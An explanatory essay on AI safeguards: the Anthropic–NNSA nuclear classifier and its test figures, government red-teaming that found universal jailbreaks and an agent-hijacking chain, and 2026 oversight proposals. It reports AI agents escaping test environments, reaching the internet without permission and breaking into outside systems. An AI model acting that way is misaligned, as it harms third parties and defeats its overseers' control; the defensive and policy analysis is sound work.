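Like OpenAI's reviewers in the Tumbler Ridge case, Anthropic lacked relevant knowledge that another organisation held. Its software could scan what people asked Claude, but its staff didn't know which questions suggested that someone was building a nuclear weapon. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to prevent nuclear proliferation, did know but couldn't see Claude's traffic.

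In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and a government agency had built a classifier to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear topics from harmless ones. The classifier is the clearest public example of a safeguard built this way, and Anthropic published enough figures for outsiders to check some of its claims.

### From red teaming to a classifier

The work began in April 2024, when NNSA started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could use it to develop weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used such an advanced model in a top secret environment. There, NNSA's specialists could ask questions that would give away secrets if asked elsewhere. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot that ran until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings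 because of their sensitivity, so the public doesn't know whether Claude ever gave dangerous help.

After about a year of red teaming, Anthropic and NNSA moved on to building a safeguard.

1. **Indicators.** NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of signs that separate possible weapons development from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's team.
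2. **Classifier.** Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.
3. **Test prompts.** Anthropic couldn't give NNSA its users' conversations, and NNSA couldn't give Anthropic classified material. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
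4. **Validation.** Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and the two repeated the cycle.
5. **Deployment.** Anthropic began running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards.

Anthropic describes bridging the gap between a security agency and a private company as harder than the technical work, which is believable because classifiers were routine for the company by then. Another partnership could most usefully copy the first and third steps. NNSA condensed secret knowledge into a list it was allowed to share, and the artificial prompts gave both sides test material without exposing state secrets or private chats.

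The variety of the artificial prompts is also limited by what the people and models that wrote them could come up with. A real weapon-builder would probably hide his purpose, and a student might phrase an innocent question in an alarming way.

### What the test figures imply

In the test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic did not state how many prompts of each kind it used, but the three figures together reveal the approximate mix. If *c* is the share of prompts that were concerning, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

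accuracy = *cd* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*).

When *f* is zero, this becomes 0.962 = 0.948*c* + 1 − *c*, so *c* = 0.038/0.052, or about 73%. In a test of 300 prompts, about 219 would have been concerning and 81 benign.

Eighty-one prompts is a small sample for a claim of no false positives. If the true false-positive rate were *f*, the chance of seeing no errors in 81 independent prompts would be (1 − *f*)⁸¹. This falls to 5% when *f* is about 3.6%, so the test can't rule out lower rates at the usual 95% confidence.

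| If the true false-positive rate were | Chance of no errors in 81 benign prompts | False flags per 100,000 harmless nuclear conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 92% | 100 |
| 1% | 44% | 1,000 |
| 3.6% | 5% | 3,600 |

A team of reviewers could easily handle the first row but would be overwhelmed by the last, especially as real attempts at nuclear misuse are surely very rare. Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions", but the test was too small to support that. About 3,000 benign prompts without an error would have shown that the false-positive rate was below 0.1%. These prompts would have been easy to generate, and NNSA's experts wouldn't have had to check most of them, because labeling a question about radiotherapy doesn't require a weapons specialist.

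The detection rate has a firmer basis. The classifier missed about 11 of roughly 219 concerning prompts, which gives a 95% range of roughly 91% to 97%. But this range accounts only for chance in which prompts of this kind were sampled. Anthropic also refined the classifier between rounds, and its account doesn't mention setting aside new prompts for the final measurement. If the last test reused prompts that had guided the refinement, the figures probably make the classifier look somewhat better than it is.

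Accuracy, usually rounded to 96% in headlines, is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the classifier. With equal numbers of concerning and benign prompts, the same classifier would have scored 97.4%. On real traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, a program that called every conversation benign would score almost 100% without catching any harmful ones. The figures are also easy to mix up. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* carries a correction because it first described the 5.2% figure as harmless conversations that the classifier wrongly flagged, rather than harmful ones that it missed.

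### What happened on real traffic

When the classifier ran on real conversations, it wrongly flagged some users who were only discussing events in the Middle East that had brought nuclear weapons into the news. Anthropic also used a model to review and summarize flagged conversations in groups, and this review correctly identified these conversations as harmless.

This is a good example of why developers use several layers, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it. It also points to a weakness in the test, because the artificial prompts apparently didn't cover the kind of news burst that caused the false alarms. A burst like that produces many similar errors at once, but the calculation above treats each error as independent, so it understates how bad a single week could be.

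Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught real concerning content. In its example, the classifier flagged the company's own red-teamers, who were running routine tests with deliberately concerning prompts and didn't know it was active. Such blind tests are valuable because the testers can't adjust their prompts to suit the classifier. But Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts there were or what share the classifier caught, and staff who write openly alarming requests are easier to detect than a careful proliferator. The announcement gives no example of the classifier catching an outsider, though the company might have security reasons to keep one quiet.

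Detection also depends on the share of traffic checked. If Anthropic checked a random 10% of conversations, the classifier would flag any given harmful conversation only about 9.5% of the time. Someone who had 20 such conversations would have about an 86% chance of being flagged at least once, if the detections were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since a person whose wording gets past the classifier once is likely to use similar wording again.

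### When government testers try to break the safeguards

The nuclear project tested whether a classifier could recognise undisguised prompts. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, and the UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, have tested the harder case, in which a skilled person tries to get past a company's safeguards.

This cooperation goes back to August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. NIST said the institute would work closely with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements to the companies. At first the two institutes mostly tested new models' capabilities before release, as in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a joint exercise from December 2024. They later moved on to attacking the companies' safeguards.

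Both companies published accounts of that work on 12 September 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers the classifiers that stop people from using prompts to bypass Claude's restrictions. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two projects, one on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf, and one on safeguards against biological weapons.

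| | Anthropic's classifiers | ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI's biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | CAISI and the UK institute | CAISI | The UK institute |
| Access | Early versions, models with no protection, design documents, live classifier scores | Early access, then the released product | Prototypes, models without some guardrails, internal rules, the written reasoning of safety monitors |
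| Faults | Several ways to disguise harmful requests, including universal jailbreaks | Two new security flaws | More than a dozen reported vulnerabilities |
| Response | Patches, better detection and a redesign of part of the system | A fix within one business day | Changes to the product, to enforcement and to classifier training |

A universal jailbreak gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question, so it is far more serious than a trick that works once. When the government testers found one that Anthropic's detection methods missed, the company restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

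The ChatGPT Agent case shows what the agency's expertise added. While OpenAI was testing and releasing the product that summer, CAISI's team found two conventional software flaws in it. The team at first thought that attackers couldn't use the flaws because other protections stood in the way, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. A cybersecurity team that knew nothing about agents might have dismissed the flaws as harmless.

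The UK institute's testers began attacking prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI strengthened the prototypes after each round of attacks, and the two teams met about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could keep working. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and their attempts set off many automated flags. OpenAI concludes that a real attacker would probably get banned before finishing. That seems likely for someone with a single account, but less so for a group that spreads its attempts over hundreds of accounts.

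The testers succeeded largely because they could see the classifiers' scores or the monitors' reasoning and learn from each failed attempt, which an ordinary attacker can't do. Some of the faults they found would be much harder for such an attacker to find. It is still better to repair them early, because design documents can leak and attackers get better.

Most of the public evidence for this comes from the two companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* are brief notices that refer readers to the companies' posts, though the second also confirms that the institute had access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. The companies' accounts are believable because they describe embarrassing faults in some detail. But the faults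 they describe were fixed, and readers can't tell whether the testers also found faults that remained.

Later results suggest that much work remains. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, published its own tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that the guardrails on all four failed to stop investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks. They failed even on two products from companies that had worked closely with government testers for more than two years and had strengthened particular safeguards as a result.

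### Khlaaf's objections

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, questions whether the nuclear classifier addresses a real danger. In an October 2025 interview with *Wired*, she argued that a model is only as good as its training data. If Claude had never learned nuclear secrets, NNSA's tests might have shown only that it had none to reveal, which would be little evidence of how thorough the tests were. She thought such an inconclusive result was a poor basis for a classifier. She also asked whether largely unregulated companies should have access to such sensitive national security data.

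Anthropic replied in the same article that much of its safety work is building systems early for risks that may come later, and that the classifier is an example.

Her first objection, about the evidence, is fair. NNSA's findings are secret, so no outsider can check whether Claude was ever dangerous in this field. Even if Claude wasn't, the classifier could still be useful, because it examines what users are trying to do. Someone who repeatedly asks for help with a weapon is worth investigating even if every answer is useless. In that case, though, the classifier mainly produces leads for investigators, and Anthropic would overstate its value by presenting it as a barrier to building a nuclear weapon.

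Anthropic's answer about future risks has become more persuasive since then, at least for non-nuclear weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. So a general-purpose model can become dangerous in a specialised field. The answer is less persuasive for nuclear weapons, because a builder also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply.

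Khlaaf returned to the worry about data a month later, in part of a report she co-wrote, AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). The report mainly criticises the weakening of nuclear regulation to build power plants faster for AI data centres, including plans to have generative AI draft the licensing documents. It argues that AI companies would need sensitive, project-specific data for that drafting, and that they lack the expertise to recognise nuclear secrets or manage their misuse. A model trained on such data might also reproduce it for someone who knows how to ask.

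These dangers seem smaller for the classifier than for the projects in the report. NNSA gave Anthropic a list that it had prepared for sharing and kept its classified red teaming in a secure environment. A national laboratory that uses a commercial model for weapons research exposes much more information. Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, has arranged to install OpenAI's models on a supercomputer for national security research. However, the laboratory planned to move the machine to a classified network, which should keep the researchers' questions away from the company. Even a list prepared for sharing would be of some use to a thief, because it would show which topics attract attention and which wording to avoid.

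The report also argues that attackers can always get round a model's guardrails. The government testers' results partly support this, because they kept finding new universal jailbreaks. But the UK institute's experience with OpenAI suggests that developers can make such attacks slower and much easier to notice, which helps when the attacker needs many conversations.

Part of the dispute is about the word "safeguards". In nuclear policy, it refers to the legal and technical measures, checked by inspectors, that stop states from diverting civilian material to weapons. A classifier for chatbot conversations doesn't do this, but the AI industry uses the same word for almost any protective measure. This can make a modest monitoring tool sound like part of the non-proliferation system.

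### Which harms have an expert agency

Anthropic suggests that others can repeat the nuclear partnership in other areas of national security, but few other harms meet all the conditions that favored this one. NNSA was an unusually good partner because it had knowledge that no company could lawfully get elsewhere, and its experts could agree on which prompts were concerning. Much of the danger was also visible in the text, and Anthropic had no commercial reason to want customers who were building nuclear weapons.

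| Harm | Who has the expertise | What they could contribute | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | NNSA | Indicators and checked labels | Almost no real cases to learn from |
| Cyberattacks | NSA and CISA in the US | Traces of current intrusions | Defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers |
| Biological weapons | Government biodefence laboratories | Expert testing | Much of the same knowledge is used in ordinary medicine |
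| Images of child sexual abuse | Police and child-protection groups | Fingerprints of known images | New images match nothing on the list |
| Wrong advice about drugs | Medicines regulators | Approved doses and reports of side effects | The harm happens away from the chat |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Clinicians and researchers, but no obvious agency | Long-term studies of users | Nobody has an agreed test for it |

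A developer could at least work out whom to contact about the first five. For emotional dependence, it is hard to name an agency that could provide a tested list of warning signs, because most of that knowledge doesn't exist yet.

Suppose a company asked psychologists to label test prompts, as NNSA did. The prompt "I'd rather talk to you than to my friends" might come from a teenager who is withdrawing from everyone or from one who has had a bad day. To tell which, the psychologists would need to know how the teenager's life changed over months. Clinicians often disagreed even when they graded ChatGPT's individual replies to distressed users, and judging a whole relationship from one conversation would probably be harder. Artificial prompts wouldn't solve this, because there is no real user behind them whose life could be followed.

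The company's incentives are also worse, because a chatbot company may profit from users who can't stop talking to it. It would be a mistake to let the company alone decide how much use is too much. A useful partnership would probably look more like a medical study. A public health institute could recruit volunteers who agreed to share their conversations, follow their sleep, friendships and mood for a year or two, and publish the results whether or not the company liked them. The company would supply the logs and could later use the findings to build a classifier.

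For now, developers do most of their mental-health testing themselves. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports tests on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations in-house. These three problems are more clearly defined than dependence, and clinicians have worked on them for decades.

### Adoption, and the partnerships in 2026

In its August 2025 announcement, Anthropic said it hoped the partnership would be "a blueprint that any AI developer can use". It planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool.

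No other developer appears to have announced that it uses the classifier or has built one like it with NNSA. One may have done so quietly, since a company has little reason to tell proliferators what it is looking for. But with no public adopter after more than a year, the blueprint is unproven. "Easily" may also have been optimistic, because a new partner would need its own arrangement with NNSA, its own tests and reviewers who understand the flags. Even if all the large American companies adopted the safeguard, it would not cover open-weight models.

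In late 2025, when Anthropic announced a wider research partnership with the Department of Energy, it listed the classifier among its "past projects" with the department, which may only mean that the building work was finished. A political dispute also affected the original partnership. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out, after the company refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out its use for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

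The dispute put the project in doubt, although it had nothing to do with the classifier. An NNSA spokesperson confirmed that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House led a thaw in relations, but by June the two sides were fighting again, this time over the export controls that took Anthropic's best models offline.

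Neither side appears to have announced what the review decided about the nuclear work. Anthropic's documents offer only weak evidence that the testing ended. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, has a section on radiological and nuclear risks, while the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers chemical and biological risks but has no nuclear section. However, the company may just have reorganised its reports.

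Anthropic could keep running the classifier without NNSA because it already has the indicators, but the classifier would probably get worse over time. Users would find new ways to phrase things, and Anthropic would have nobody with the right clearance to tell it whether an unfamiliar cluster of questions was dangerous. NNSA also can't red-team new versions of Claude in a classified setting if it isn't allowed to use them.

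The joint work with Britain has also become harder. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 request that OpenAI and Anthropic keep new models from the UK institute until the US government has tested them. An administration official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, and said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

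Letting a government protect its own networks first makes some sense, since a model that is very good at finding security flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands. But the UK institute's best results came from months of access to prototypes before release, and it can't repeat them if it has to wait for access. The delay would matter less if the American tests were as thorough and their results were reported as openly, but outsiders can't easily judge that. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported in August that the administration had settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, but it had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

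## What partnership is now proposed between AI companies, government and the public?

The partnerships proposed in 2026 are much broader than the one behind the nuclear classifier, in which one company and one agency dealt with one kind of harm. The proposals differ mainly in who would check a developer's work and what would happen if the work is bad. The White House wants companies to check themselves, with help from auditors they choose. Rival proposals would give more of that job to auditors with deeper access, government-licensed private verifiers, insurers or judges.

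### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

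Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news-agency report, reproduces most of the text. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company then promises four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes more exactly:

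1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. (Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want.) It also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** This team ensures that the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", and that someone fixes any problems.
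3. **An outside check.** An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the same controls are working as intended.
4. **Board oversight.** An "independent committee of the board of directors" receives reports from everyone above and ensures that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. In return for these promises, they got the president's endorsement and, for now, no new rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

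Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Mascellino points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and it has no penalties or timetable. It doesn't name any auditors either, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead customers about safety, so it might be able to act against one that signed publicly but never hired an auditor. But without a deadline, it would be hard to show when the company had broken its word.

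The first layer is better than much of the existing law in its scope, which includes training as well as deployment, and unintended access to other people's systems even if nobody dies. The Hugging Face breach fell below California's reporting threshold, but it would clearly have counted as a failure under the accord.

As worded, the other three layers mostly check whether the company's controls work as intended, but a control can work as intended and still be inadequate. Suppose half of a company's dangerous failures come from faulty controls and half from problems for which nobody designed a control. If the internal team and the outside auditor each independently miss 20% of the first kind, only 4% of those get past both. But neither would look for the second kind, so 52% of all dangerous failures would get through. The visa applications may be an example of the second kind. A good auditor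 would probably raise such gaps anyway, but a company could hire one who didn't and still comply with the accord.

The internal team also needs real power. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists the choices that determine whether such a team is useful: what it audits, how often, who employs its members and which sensitive information they may see. The accord settles only part of this, by putting the team inside the company.

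Board safety committees aren't new either. OpenAI has had one since 2024, and it can delay a model's release. That power was of little use when agents escaped from an internal test, because there was no release to delay. Fan and Nguyen, who study how AI start-ups govern themselves, want corporate law to require such a committee. This would at least stop a company from abolishing its committee when it became inconvenient.

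### A demand for immediate disclosure

The accord aims to prevent incidents, while a separate body, the Super Intelligence Force, seeks reports of those that still occur. Trump put four officials in charge of it: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The force has no budget or legal authority, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

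In its October demand for immediate disclosure, it warned that delays "will not be tolerated". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will lead a working group on the accord. Michael will build the reporting channel, which is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. At its first meeting, the force discussed no new laws or rules.

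The channel will partly overlap with the one in the federal guidance on control incidents. Hoefer explains that the force is looking more broadly at incidents with advanced models. A developer whose agent breaks into another company may therefore report it to two sets of officials, and it would be simpler if both accepted the same report.

A bigger problem is that Ferguson, one of the force's leaders, also heads the FTC, so any company that reports candidly to the force is informing the head of an agency that may bring a case against it. The FTC has already opened an inquiry into two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and into METR, over agents that escaped from their test environments. Because the inquiry includes METR, other outside investigators may wonder whether looking into an incident will get them investigated too.

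The force seems to have noticed the problem. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software company, reports that the force advised federal agencies in November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. The news item is weak evidence. The measure it describes is a mild form of the safe harbour that GovAI recommends trying.

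Such advice would protect a company only from federal regulators, so state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still use what they learned. In the earlier example, a developer faced $100 million in liability if it reported an incident and about $20 million on average if it kept quiet. If federal penalties were a tenth of the $100 million, removing them would still leave the developer facing $90 million if it reported. The threat of public anger, or of losing the president's favour, may well give companies a stronger reason to report.

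### Early access for the government

The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers the period before release. It told several agencies to develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at hacking, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government early access to such models.

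BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, explains that the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other "trusted partners". Those partners also get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The general public gets the model after that, although people often describe the 30 days as the period before public release. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

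The exchange makes sense in principle. The company gives up some time, and the government gets a chance to repair its own networks before attackers have the model. Hospitals and power companies may get the same chance. The public benefits if those repairs happen, though the order contains little about harms unrelated to hacking.

The government's enforcement powers are less clear. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the order couldn't lawfully have created a compulsory licensing system, because that would require either a new law or an existing power, and the order invokes no such power. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the benchmark as groundwork for a compulsory system that the same order rules out.

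In practice the government already has some control over releases, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in June. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that OpenAI got the administration's approval for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in July. The think tank is a persistent critic of Trump, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects that a president could use the same informal power to favour friends and punish enemies, with no court to check him.

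The secrecy around the framework for early access strengthens that objection. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), but the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train its model to do badly on them. The rules about who decides, how long a decision takes and how a company can appeal don't need the same protection.

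### Sharing information between companies

Developers can also warn one another. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which Anthropic planned to share its nuclear classifier, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about flaws in models, threats to them and worrying new capabilities. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Banks and power companies have had such centres for decades and use them to share technical signs of an attack so that others can block it.

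The June order adds an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* lists among the order's main measures. Companies and critical infrastructure operators would again volunteer to take part, using the clearinghouse to work together on software flaws.

Sharing of this kind could have made a difference in 2026. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A short warning to other developers might have led them to check their own test environments that week. It might also have prompted someone to ask OpenAI what it was doing about the problem.

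Companies may withhold the most useful warnings because these are often the most embarrassing. A company will readily tell its rivals about a foreign hacking group that threatens them all. It has less reason to tell them that its own AI agents escaped, especially if the rivals sell to the same customers. A company can also join, read everyone else's warnings and contribute very little. None of these arrangements gives information directly to the public, which learns about a problem only if a member decides to publish it.

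In September, *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that AI companies had privately discussed creating a new safety body. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

One precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that can fine or expel American stockbrokers. It works because the law requires nearly all brokers that deal with the public to belong, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. But an AI company expelled from a voluntary association can carry on as before, as Microsoft and Amazon did after they declined to sign the accord.

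### Auditors with deeper access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes a much more demanding version of the accord's third layer. It defines an audit as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep and secure access to non-public information. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including models the company uses only internally.

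This fixes the problem with "operating as intended", because an auditor who compares the company with an outside standard can find that a control is missing. It would also have covered internal models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and have to trust some of what the company tells them. At level 4, they verify continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The proposal treats level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The upper levels need tools that don't fully exist yet.

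The levels are useful because "independently audited" can otherwise describe audits of very different depth. A hospital that reads about METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face breach cannot easily tell that the investigation was much shallower than a year-long audit would have been. A published level would make the difference clear, and an insurer or a regulator could set a minimum level.

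They also show that the accord leaves much unsettled. A company could satisfy the third layer with a week's visit by a friendly consultant or with a permanent team that reads its internal logs. The main practical obstacle to a permanent team is that very few organisations can read an agent's transcripts and judge what went wrong, and six companies would now need one at the same time.

California's proposed Assure Act would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 7 December 2026). If the bill passes, outside audits would become a legal requirement in the state where most of the accord's signatories have their headquarters.

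### Licensed verifiers, insurers and judges

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that the government decide what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers. It would then license private firms, or verifiers, to work out how to achieve and check that result. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these verifiers, and a verifier whose clients kept causing harm would lose its licence.

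This approach is attractive because the government only has to judge results, while verifiers compete to find better tests. But verifiers may also compete by being lenient. If one passes 95% of models and another passes 70%, most developers will prefer the first, unless officials regularly recheck its work. Rechecking requires some of the expertise the government hoped it wouldn't need.

SB 813, a 2025 California bill that did not become law, proposed a version of this idea. In its original form, the bill would have given developers certified by an approved body some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. These terms were generous to companies, because the people harmed would have lost part of their legal claim based on an audit they had no say in.

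*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, a company owned by the members it insures. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. Members would have a financial reason to be strict because they would share losses. If ten members share losses equally and one causes $500 million of damage, each pays $50 million. An inspection that lowered the chance of such a loss by ten percentage points would save each member $5 million on average.

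This is a clever way to make rivals care about one another's mistakes, and it needs little from the government. However, an insurer has little reason to measure harms that no one can claim for. A bank can claim for damage that an agent does to its systems, but a court may not accept a claim from a teenager who has grown dependent on a chatbot. A pool of a few similar companies could also run out of money after one catastrophe.

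Anthropic has drafted a bill under which the Commerce Department could ask a court to block the release of a model that poses an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* points out that Commerce would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. In June, the government used an informal version of this power against Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

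Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credits Anthropic with proposing a test that a court can enforce, which he considers far more useful than voluntary principles. He also warns that regulated companies tend to propose requirements they can meet themselves. Both points seem right. A judge who has to give reasons is a clear improvement on an unexplained export order. But none of the known agent incidents of 2026 came near the bill's threshold of imminent risk, and a risk usually remains debatable until the harm has begun. Much will depend on what evidence the court accepts, and Anthropic had not published the full draft by late October.

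*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) would put the duty on individual engineers instead. They would need a licence to build commercial AI products, as doctors do to practise, and their profession would set and enforce the standards. If an executive dismissed an engineer's warning, the engineer could then cite a professional duty and refuse to continue. Building such a profession would take years, though, and a company could move some of the work to a country without one.

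### What the companies ask of the public

Company leaders often describe safety as something they do together with society. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave one of the clearest versions of this view in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), which argues for releasing AI gradually to give people and institutions time to adapt and let "society and AI … co-evolve" while the stakes are fairly low. Under this arrangement, the public uses the products, finds their faults and puts up with some mistakes.

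At the White House in September, leaders mostly asked for trust. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord promises that its four layers will give customers and the public this confidence.

Gradual release has advantages. For example, users noticed within days that GPT-4o was too agreeable. But gradual release works best for harms that users can see and complain about, and nobody asked the staff of Services Australia or the Philadelphia police whether they wanted to take part. The request for confidence is also a little premature, since the accord gives the public no right to read an audit. It is more reasonable to trust a company when an auditor people believe has published good results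 than when an auditor has only reported to the company's board.

### Four questions for any design

The table compares the designs on who pays, who learns the results, who can act on them and who represents the victims. Several entries are inferences because the proposals don't settle every point.

| Design | Who pays the checker? | Who sees the findings? | Who can stop a release? | Who speaks for those harmed? |
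|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Its board | The company | Nobody |
| June access framework | The government | Officials and the developer | Formally the developer; in practice the government too | Nobody |
| Sharing between companies | The members | The members | Each company for its own models | Nobody |
| Frontier AI auditing | Probably the company | The auditor and the company, plus readers of anything they publish | The company, unless a law says otherwise | Nobody directly |
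| Licensed verifiers | The company | The verifier and the officials who license it | The government, if certificates are compulsory | Plaintiffs, perhaps with weaker claims |
| Mutual insurer | All members together | The members | Nobody, but the insurer could refuse cover | Anyone with a valid claim |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Unclear | The court | A judge | The Commerce Department |

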